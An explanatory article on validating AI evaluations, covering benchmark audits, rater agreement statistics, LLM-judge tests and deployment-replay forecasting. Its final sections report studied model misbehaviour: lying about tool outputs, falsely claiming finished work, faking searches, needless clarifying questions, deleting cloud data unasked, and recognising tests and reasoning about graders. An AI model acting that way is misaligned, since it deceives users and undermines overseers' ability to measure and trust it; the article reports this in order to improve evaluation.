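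The clearest fault was in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. One of its questions mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either model could have scored higher just by reasoning better.

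### When the other evaluations may be wrong too

Psychologists traditionally compared a new test with an already validated one. Desai and colleagues point out that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated in this way, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid too. They propose comparing each new benchmark with every other that claims to measure the same concept, and comparing whole groups of benchmarks with each other.

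Averaging a new benchmark's correlations with several others reduces the effect of any one faulty benchmark. If the new benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with nine sound benchmarks and 0 with a faulty one, the average is 0.54. But averaging doesn't help if the whole group has the same fault. If ten sets of support tasks all contain tidy requests written by staff, an eleventh made of real customer messages may correlate poorly with the rest because it is the only realistic one.

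The amount of agreement doesn't show which group is right, either. Two independent evaluations that each pick the better version 70% of the time agree on 58% of decisions, and so do two that each pick it only 30% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the shop needs some other reason to think its evaluations are right more often than not, which leads back to the regress of meta-evaluation.

Comparing with several evaluations is still better than relying on one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, but nineteenth on JudgeBench, which tests whether it recognises correct answers, while Minimax M2.7 went from sixteenth to fifth. Only two judges were in the top three on all three benchmarks. The paper recommends using at least two benchmarks, chosen to cover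 both preferences and correctness. If the shop wants a judge to enforce its refund policy, a correctness benchmark is probably more relevant.

### Automated audits of evaluations

Some researchers have turned such comparisons into quality scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, scored 158 benchmarks using results that developers had reported for 117 models. The index gives roughly equal weight to three things:

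- Discrimination is how far apart the models' scores are.
- Anti-saturation is how much room remains for better scores, with more weight on the results of stronger models.
- Impact is the share of models whose developers report a result on the benchmark, again weighted by the models' strength.

The index estimates each model's strength without using the benchmark under review, which avoids some circularity. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came first with 0.68, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, came 140th with 0.22.

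As a check, Zhu and colleagues compared the index scores of benchmarks widely considered too easy with those of benchmarks still common in reports on leading models. The first group averaged 0.225 and the second 0.605. They describe this only as face validity, meaning the results look sensible. The check isn't very independent, since the index already gives higher scores to benchmarks that are difficult and frequently reported. The index also uses no data about production. "Impact" measures use by developers in their reports, not use by customers, so a benchmark could get a perfect score without containing anything a customer would ask.

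*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 benchmarks using 11 models. Its score combines three measures. Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's τ between a benchmark and others in the same field, where τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Discriminability again measures how far apart the scores are. The third measure penalises questions that a larger model fails and a smaller model from the same family passes.

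Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to evaluate benchmarks may be circular, but note that the last two measures don't depend on other benchmarks. The last one uses each model's size, a fact from outside the benchmarks, and assumes that larger models should do better. But larger models sometimes do worse, and removing the questions that show this would hide a real weakness. This measure's only inputs are model sizes and benchmark answers, so it doesn't use any facts about production either.

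With only 35% of the questions, chosen by their quality measures, they also obtained rankings with an average τ of 0.93 against the full benchmarks. Choosing questions at random gave 0.91. If a ranking hardly changes when most of the questions are removed, it is little evidence of whether the right questions were there.

An AI agent can inspect an evaluation more directly by reading its code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvalAgent, a system that writes evaluations for other agents. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, compared EvalAgent's evaluations with those from simpler systems. It read the plans, code and recorded runs, then chose a winner on five criteria: the relevance of the measurements (30%), code quality (25%) and three others (15% each).

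This kind of review can catch faults that correlations might miss. One generated evaluation scored travel plans by searching for action verbs, so a note that a museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. The reviewing agent chose the same overall winner as at least two of the three human experts in 39 of 40 cases. But the experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons, so a reviewer that always chose EvalAgent would also have agreed with them most of the time. On individual criteria, the reviewing agent matched the experts 75% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the quality of the plan.

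This check uses more facts about the product than the two indexes do. The reviewer sees the tested agent's source code, the stated requirements and records of what the agent did. But the records come from five prepared scenarios per agent, not from live use. The reviewer could notice that an evaluation never tests the refund tool, but it couldn't know how often customers ask for refunds.

### Agreement on the wrong tasks

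Two evaluations can agree perfectly even if both omit the most common customer request. Suppose 60% of the shop's requests are about parcel tracking, 20% are about refunds, and the other 20% are about account problems and disputes. A program grades one evaluation set, which contains only refund requests. An LLM judge grades the other, which contains only account problems and disputes.

| Model | Refund set | Account and dispute set | Parcel tracking (in neither set) | All production tasks |
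|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 95% | 83% |

Both sets rank the models A, B, C, so Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ are both 1. On production tasks, the order is C, B, A. Model A often misreads the courier's data, and neither set includes tracking questions. Both sets may still accurately measure how well the models apply company policy. Their agreement looks especially convincing because they contain different tasks and use different graders, and adding a third set without tracking questions could make the agreement look even stronger.

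The shop could find this mistake by reading ten random requests from its logs. The chance that none of them are about tracking a parcel is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Before launch, the shop could read the emails its human support staff already answer.

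## The case for human judgement, and how agreement between raters is measured

Someone who has worked on the shop's support desk for years can tell whether a customer would ever send a test request and whether the agent's reply would solve the problem. People who take the fourth view of validation think an evaluation set is good when experts like this accept its tasks as typical and agree with its grades.

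The main argument for human judgement is that many tasks have no answer key. A program can't check whether an apology sounds sincere the way it can check whether code runs, so a person has to decide. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note that for such tasks human judgement defines the correct label. An automated grader's authority comes from that judgement, so a team whose LLM judge disagrees with a careful panel of experts normally rewrites the judge's instructions. Experts can also grade replies before launch, when the shop has no live outcomes, and explain what is wrong with each reply.

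Human reviewers may notice faults that an automated grader wasn't designed to detect. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much one such grader misses. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code. In SWE-bench Verified, the grader runs a project's tests on an agent's change. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 changes by five AI models to three open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. On average, the share of tasks with a change they would merge was 35 percentage points lower than the share with a change that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem at all.

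The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50% and reduced the average gap to 24 points. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human-written changes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is still large, although the models date from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get.

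A program can also be stricter than people. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one specific change, so they may reject other correct solutions. This was rare in a small check by METR, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task.

### Judging tasks and judging outputs

Rating how realistic a task is and rating an output are separate jobs. To rate realism, the shop could shuffle 100 test requests with 100 live ones and have support staff guess which came from customers. This is the classifier two-sample test with people in place of the classifier. Staff may notice things a program would miss, such as a customer who quotes the refund policy by section number.

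Experts are much less reliable at judging how common a task is. They remember angry customers better than ordinary ones, and senior staff mostly see the cases that junior staff couldn't solve. A panel might correctly judge every task realistic in a set made up entirely of disputed charges, even though disputes are only 15% of traffic. The shop has to count requests in its logs to find the proportions.

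Rating an output takes different knowledge from judging whether a message sounds natural. A new employee may be able to judge the message but not whether the policy allowed the refund. The rater also needs to see what the agent saw, including the order data. The two ratings are best collected separately, because a rater who finds a request silly may otherwise mark down a good reply to it.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

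If experts can't agree with each other, their verdicts are a poor standard for judging anything else. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, but this share can be high by chance. Two raters who each pass 94% of replies at random will agree on about 89% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

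Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same overall pass rate but assigned the passes at random. In both of the following cases, two raters agree on 92 of 100 replies:

| | Mostly good replies | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first rater passes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater passes | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
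| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first case, each rater passes 94 replies, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. In the second, each passes 50, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84.

A result like 0.29 reflects a real weakness, though people sometimes dismiss it as a quirk of the formula. Most of the replies were good, and the raters failed ten between them, but both failed only two of those ten. If the shop wants to find bad replies, it can't rely on these raters to agree on which ones they are.

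Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the raters had both passed 88 replies and both failed 4, they would still agree on 92%, but kappa would be 0.46. The same shift of two replies in the balanced case would leave kappa at 0.84. Teams should therefore report the four counts along with kappa. To test whether a rubric (the written grading criteria) is clear, they should also include plenty of failures in the sample.

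Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both rate every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and in the two cases above it also comes to 0.29 and 0.84. The shop would need alpha if six employees shared 300 replies, with two people rating each reply and the pairs varying. Alpha is also better for grades from 1 to 5, because it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. If it weights disagreements by the square of the difference, a 1 and a 5 count sixteen times as much as a 4 and a 5.

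Many teams want alpha or kappa to be at least 0.8. Klaus Krippendorff suggested that threshold for alpha, with 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. For kappa, Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977 calling anything above 0.8 "almost perfect", but admitted their divisions were arbitrary. How much agreement a team needs depends on what it will do with the ratings. An alpha of 0.6 may be enough to compare two versions of an agent over a thousand replies, if the raters' mistakes affect both versions equally, but 0.85 may be too low for deciding which individual customers to accuse of fraud.

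### From the first ratings to an automated judge

Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a guide for product teams, describes how to get from a rough rubric to labels that people can agree on. Two of the shop's experts would begin by independently rating the same 100 replies, so that their agreement shows how clear the rubric is. The shop should shuffle the replies separately for each expert, because their order may also affect the ratings. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, discuss a dataset of word-similarity ratings and warn that seeing "professor, botanist" just before "professor, cucumber" might change the second rating.

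The experts then discuss the replies they disagreed on. For each one, they work out which part of the rubric caused the disagreement and what rule would settle similar cases. Suppose a reply correctly refuses a refund but doesn't mention that the customer can appeal, and one expert passes it while the other fails it. They might add a rule that every refusal must say that the customer can appeal, then relabel all the refusals. If they still can't agree about a reply, a senior expert decides and records the reason.

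Agreement on these 100 replies will now be higher, partly because the experts remember what they decided. To find out whether the rubric has improved, they need to rate a new batch independently, and the agreement on that batch is the figure to report.

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies let one domain expert set the standard. This saves time and prevents stalemates, but a company with only one person's labels can't tell whether another expert would agree. It could at least check its expert's consistency by having them regrade some old replies without seeing the original grades.

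The team then compares the LLM judge with the human labels. Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. The team uses 10–20% of them as examples for the judge's prompt and 40–45% to improve the prompt. It saves the rest for one final test, because a prompt adjusted many times may fit the examples used to improve it and do worse on new ones.

The comparison should separate the two kinds of error, missed failures and false alarms. Suppose 3% of the shop's replies are bad. A judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 97% of the time but catches none of the bad replies. A second judge catches 80% of bad replies and passes 95% of good ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it catches 24 of the 30 bad ones but also flags about 49 of the 970 good ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. The shop might accept this if people review every warning, but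 not if the judge blocks replies automatically.

These rates are rough when the test set is small. If the judge catches 32 of 40 bad replies, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The rates may also differ between versions of the agent, so the test set needs replies from each version.

### Criteria drift

The labelling procedure lets experts change the rubric after they have seen the agent's replies. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people can hardly avoid this. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are, a circular problem they call "criteria drift".

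The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes automated checks for them and keeps the checks that best match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine professionals who had built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Their assigned task was to check a model's attempts to extract the names of up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants could change the task, but only one did.

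Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether the model should list Nike if the tweet only contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Consistent grades can also hide a change of mind, since one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

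The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't show how common it is or how much it affects scores. The participants volunteered because the problem interested them, and nearly all of them worked on the same task. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would have kept changing with more time, but their sessions were too short to test this. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar warn teams not to underestimate the problem. They base this on teaching and project work, and Shankar led the original study, so the warning isn't independent confirmation.

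Some of these changes improve the rubric. For example, the shop's experts may only realise after reading several conversations that being handed over to a human frustrates customers. But the participants who went from "all" to "most" were adjusting the standard to what the model could do. If 60 of 100 replies pass under a strict rule and 80 pass under a looser one, the score rises by 20 points even though the product hasn't changed.

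This is awkward for anyone who wants to write down what counts as good, then measure every future version against it. Welty and colleagues compare human-rated datasets to scientific instruments, and by their definition, changing the guidelines creates a new instrument. Scores from before and after a change in the rubric aren't comparable unless someone regrades the old replies.

The shop can still keep the standard fixed for one comparison at a time. Its experts revise the rubric using one batch of replies, freeze it, and then grade another batch from both versions of the agent without knowing which version wrote each reply. If a later model makes new kinds of mistakes, the experts will have to revise the rubric and regrade the earlier replies.

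### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

How often an LLM judge should agree with experts depends on how often the experts agree with each other. A judge that matches their majority verdict 80% of the time is poor if individual experts match that verdict 95% of the time, and very good if they match it 75% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the LLM with each human in turn. The test needs at least three people who have labelled 50 to 100 items.

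Suppose three experts label the same 100 replies as good or bad. The test sets Expert A aside and checks, for each reply, whether A or the LLM agrees more with the other two. Say the LLM does better on 10 replies, A does better on 14, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the LLM does at least as well as A on 86% of replies, and A does at least as well as the LLM on 90%.

The next step is to test whether the LLM's 86% is significantly higher than A's 90% minus an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The procedure repeats these steps for Experts B and C and corrects for the number of comparisons. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

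The result depends heavily on the allowance. On the same labels, the LLM clearly wins against Expert A with an allowance of 20 points (p is about 0.001) but not with 10 (p is about 0.11). A pass therefore means that the LLM isn't much worse than a person, and the team decides how much worse is acceptable.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs with several prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed on nine of the ten, but success varied between criteria even within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

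The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test*, by a group that includes the three people who proposed the earlier test, removes this requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the gap between the experts' alpha and 1, so an alpha of 0.70 may fall to 0.67. The procedure repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the LLM passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

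Omar and colleagues ran the new test on 18 LLMs and 20 datasets. With their default prompt, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of up to five prompts for each combination, it passed in 95, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the prompts on the same data. Every LLM passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one about persuasiveness.

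One dataset, a collection of small photographs, included correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test made the right decisions. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is reassuring for questions with a clear answer, but no such check is possible for tone or helpfulness.

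Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, because the experts already agreed so little that the LLM could hardly lower their agreement. This cut-off has a better basis than the usual 0.8 because it comes from a known failure of this particular test.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

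Both tests treat each label as the rater's one true opinion, but a rater may think either of two answers is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Suppose raters must say whether a blunt reply is rude, and 20% say yes. Those 20% may be sure it is rude, while everyone else is sure it isn't. Or nobody may be sure it is rude, but 40% think either answer is reasonable and half of them happened to choose yes. The labels are the same in both cases, but 20% of raters would accept "rude" in the first and 40% in the second. If the shop wants to review every reply that at least 30% of raters could reasonably call rude, it needs to know which case it has. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. The team has to tell raters how to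 record their doubts, for example by choosing "maybe" when both answers are reasonable.

Forced answers can also make a good judge look bad. If experts usually choose "no" when in doubt and the LLM usually chooses "yes", they will seem to disagree about replies they see the same way. Across 11 rating tasks, judges selected with forced answers performed up to about 30% worse than judges selected using all the answers that raters found reasonable. In a task about toxic online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on agreement with forced answers and Mistral Small came second from last, but Mistral Small came first once the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers.

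But the toxicity data contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. In an early version of the analysis, this assumption changed which judge's filtering decisions better matched those based on human ratings. With an assumed share of 20%, Claude's decisions matched 68% of the time and Mistral's 52%. With 30%, Claude's matched 55% of the time and Mistral's 84%.

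Husain and Shankar favour pass-or-fail grades because raters can hide their uncertainty in the middle of a five-point scale. Their advice is compatible with that of Guerdan and colleagues if the rubric tells raters what to do when in doubt, for instance to fail any reply that a reasonable customer could find rude. This may also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations, one rating per item on a task that dealt with doubtful cases was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task that didn't.

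### Shared errors and informative disagreement

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the shop has extended its refund period from 14 days to 30 and nobody has told the support desk. All three experts will fail a reply that correctly grants a refund on day 20. Their kappa may be 1, and an LLM judge that learned from their labels will pass the alternative annotator test. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the LLM limits any test that relies on human labels. Only someone who compares the labels with the current policy will find the mistake, so human judgement doesn't obviously end the regress of meta-evaluation.

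People easily give experts' labels more authority than they deserve. According to Welty and colleagues, researchers showed that crowd workers could produce much the same language labels as linguists. Many people who then started using crowd workers assumed that the linguists' labels were perfect, which the linguists had never claimed.

Experts also can't tell from a good answer how the model produced it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends moving to another benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. A maintainer would be right to merge a correct solution that a model had memorised, but that solution would be little evidence of whether the model could fix a new problem.

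Disagreement between raters can be useful information. An LLM judge can pass Omar and colleagues' test by siding with the majority, but if most raters find a joke friendly and those from one country find it insulting, the shop would want to know that before using it there. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three raters per item from every group. In METR's study, the maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes but rated about 85% of them at least four-fifths ready. Roughly half of the rejected changes were therefore nearly finished, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about final details.

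Even large disagreements between raters may not affect a team's decision. Ellen Voorhees of NIST showed this for search engines in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Three assessors judged which documents were relevant to each of about 50 queries. For each pair of assessors, the documents both called relevant made up only 42% to 49% of those that either called relevant. Voorhees then ranked the search systems many times, using different mixtures of the assessors' judgements. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.94, which means only about 3% of pairs of systems changed order. The systems' scores changed, but their order stayed much the same because a strict assessor lowers every system's score.

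Rankings are less stable when raters disagree more about one system's work than another's. METR found that GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, so a maintainer who cares a lot about style would lower GPT-5's score more than the Anthropic models' scores. The shop can check for this with its existing labels by calculating a separate score for each version of its agent from each expert's grades. If the same version scores highest with every expert, their disagreements don't change which version the shop should choose.

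## Does a logged task behave the same when it is replayed in a test?

Suppose a customer wrote to the shop in March, "it came broken again, can I get my money back?" The agent looked up the order, asked for a photograph and issued a refund. In June the shop tests a new version of the agent on the same request. The order database now lists the refund as paid, so a good agent would refuse a second one. If the new agent asks which item broke, the next customer message in the log is still the photograph the old agent asked for. The test also leaves out the earlier conversation that "again" refers to, which the live agent could read.

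Views of validation first differ here. People who sample from logs consider the March request a real task wherever the agent attempts it, while people who judge an evaluation by what it predicts want evidence that the replayed copy gives the same results as the original.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large test of this kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called Deployment Simulation, which has five steps:

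1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and measure how often it flags the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
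5. After the release, run the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the graders are frozen, a gap between forecast and outcome can't come from a change in grading. But a good forecast doesn't show that the graders are accurate. A grader that misses half of all failures in both the replay and live use will produce matching but wrong failure rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gives three changes from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

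The data came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI staff, Enterprise customers, API developers, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. That last exclusion matters here because conversations that depend on a file are among the most likely to change when replayed.

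### How good the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
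| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. Its rate tripled between the two models, and the replay forecast this almost exactly. Confirmation hacking, in which the model asks needless questions instead of doing the task, fell by more than half, roughly as forecast. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was forecast to nearly disappear. Its rate tripled instead, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

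Across all three release changes, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 like a rise from 100 to 200. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the common ones high and the rare ones low will have a strong correlation. On the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the forecasts' correlation with the live rates is about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

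The formal comparison led to the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right. The replay did better than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would hold in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. A team can't choose its method based on this split, because it doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The split also favors the replay, because a forecast of "no change" is automatically wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the categories that changed that much.

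The replay was better than the baseline, OpenAI's stress set of difficult conversations, at predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Across the three release changes, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay got the direction right for 12 of them and the stress set for 7. Three of the stress set's six misses were on extremism, where every model scored perfectly on the set, so it predicted no change. Excluding those three, the replay was right on 9 of 10 and the stress set on 7. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the replay was right 20 times and the stress set 16 times.

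OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that rates estimated by replay were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or as 6.7. It adds that the experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The automated search for new misbehaviour also had one success. It found calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, the model with which the behaviour first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one failure, a fairly common one that the researchers already knew about when they ran the search.

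### Dividing the error between the tasks and the test environment

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users ask for different things, or because the test environment differs from production. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the tasks are the same, any difference between the replay and the live rates must come from the environment or from chance. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so any difference between it and this replay must come from the tasks.

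The shop could do the same with its support agent. Suppose the new version fails in 4% of live conversations and in 8% of the same conversations when they are replayed. The test environment then doubles the failure rate. The original forecast, based on the old version's conversations, was 6%, so using older tasks lowered the rate by a quarter. Together, the two effects make the forecast 1.5 times the live rate (2 × 0.75). That is closer to the live rate than the environment's doubling alone because the effects partly cancel.

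For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the production software and has since been replaced. This makes sense because people probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2, but a browser tool that works differently in the test can nearly switch a behaviour on or off.

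This is good news for teams that replay logs, because they can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They can also run the same-model check before a release. If the shop's current agent fails in 4% of live conversations but 8% of replayed ones, the shop knows its test is wrong before trying anything new.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for a later version of the method. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of the errors for deceptive behaviour.

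The same document compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by replaying the same conversations with both. As with simulated customers, a distortion in the test environment harms this comparison only if it affects one model more than the other.

The absolute rates remain much less certain. In April, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects changes in the measurement.

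### Whether models can tell a test from live use

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If so, a test can have the right tasks and tools and still produce a lower failure rate than the model has in production.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's live conversations, replays of live conversations, and runs on traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each one and classified it as live use or a test. Other copies checked the model's written reasoning for two signs of awareness: explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people will grade or oversee the model.

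| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot because of their format, which included exam-style questions and requests to save an answer in a file called "solution.py". The live conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

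Awareness also seemed to affect what the model did. A monitor scored how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average scores were 50.5 and 72.7 in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.08 in live use. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since several of the alignment tests are designed to tempt the model to cheat.

The similar rates for live and replayed conversations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both contain messages from real users, and a classifier that relies mostly on those messages will treat them alike. The result shows that the replay added no obvious giveaway. A stricter test would give the classifier a live ending and a replayed ending of the same conversation and have it identify which is the replay. Even a replay that the model cannot distinguish from live use could be inaccurate, because the model will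 still behave differently if its browser works differently.

The shop can rerun the classifier test with its agent's underlying model as the classifier, then read the model's explanations to look for giveaways, such as a customer called "Test User".

### Simulating tools

Chat replies often need no tools, but agents may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A team can't test an unreleased agent on live systems, because the agent might delete something, and the team usually can't rebuild those systems as they were when the task was logged. Trace2Eval restored a user's files, but those are only part of what a tool might read or change.

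Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, all of which had a full record of the code at the time. The model playing the tools had four kinds of help:

- It could read the original session. If the new agent made the same call as the old one, it could return the same result, including a temporary failure.
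- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it.
- It could search a database of past tool calls and their results.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same opening, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when it was produced with none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it was produced with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

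That figure depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the results, so it may have missed its own mistakes. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, using that model as the judge, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. The newer judge may have been better at spotting mistakes, or the new agent's sessions may have been harder to simulate. The original session also helps less when the new agent takes a different path, which is when a team most needs to know what the new agent would do.

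Some evidence suggests that the resulting rates are realistic. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users would object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model.

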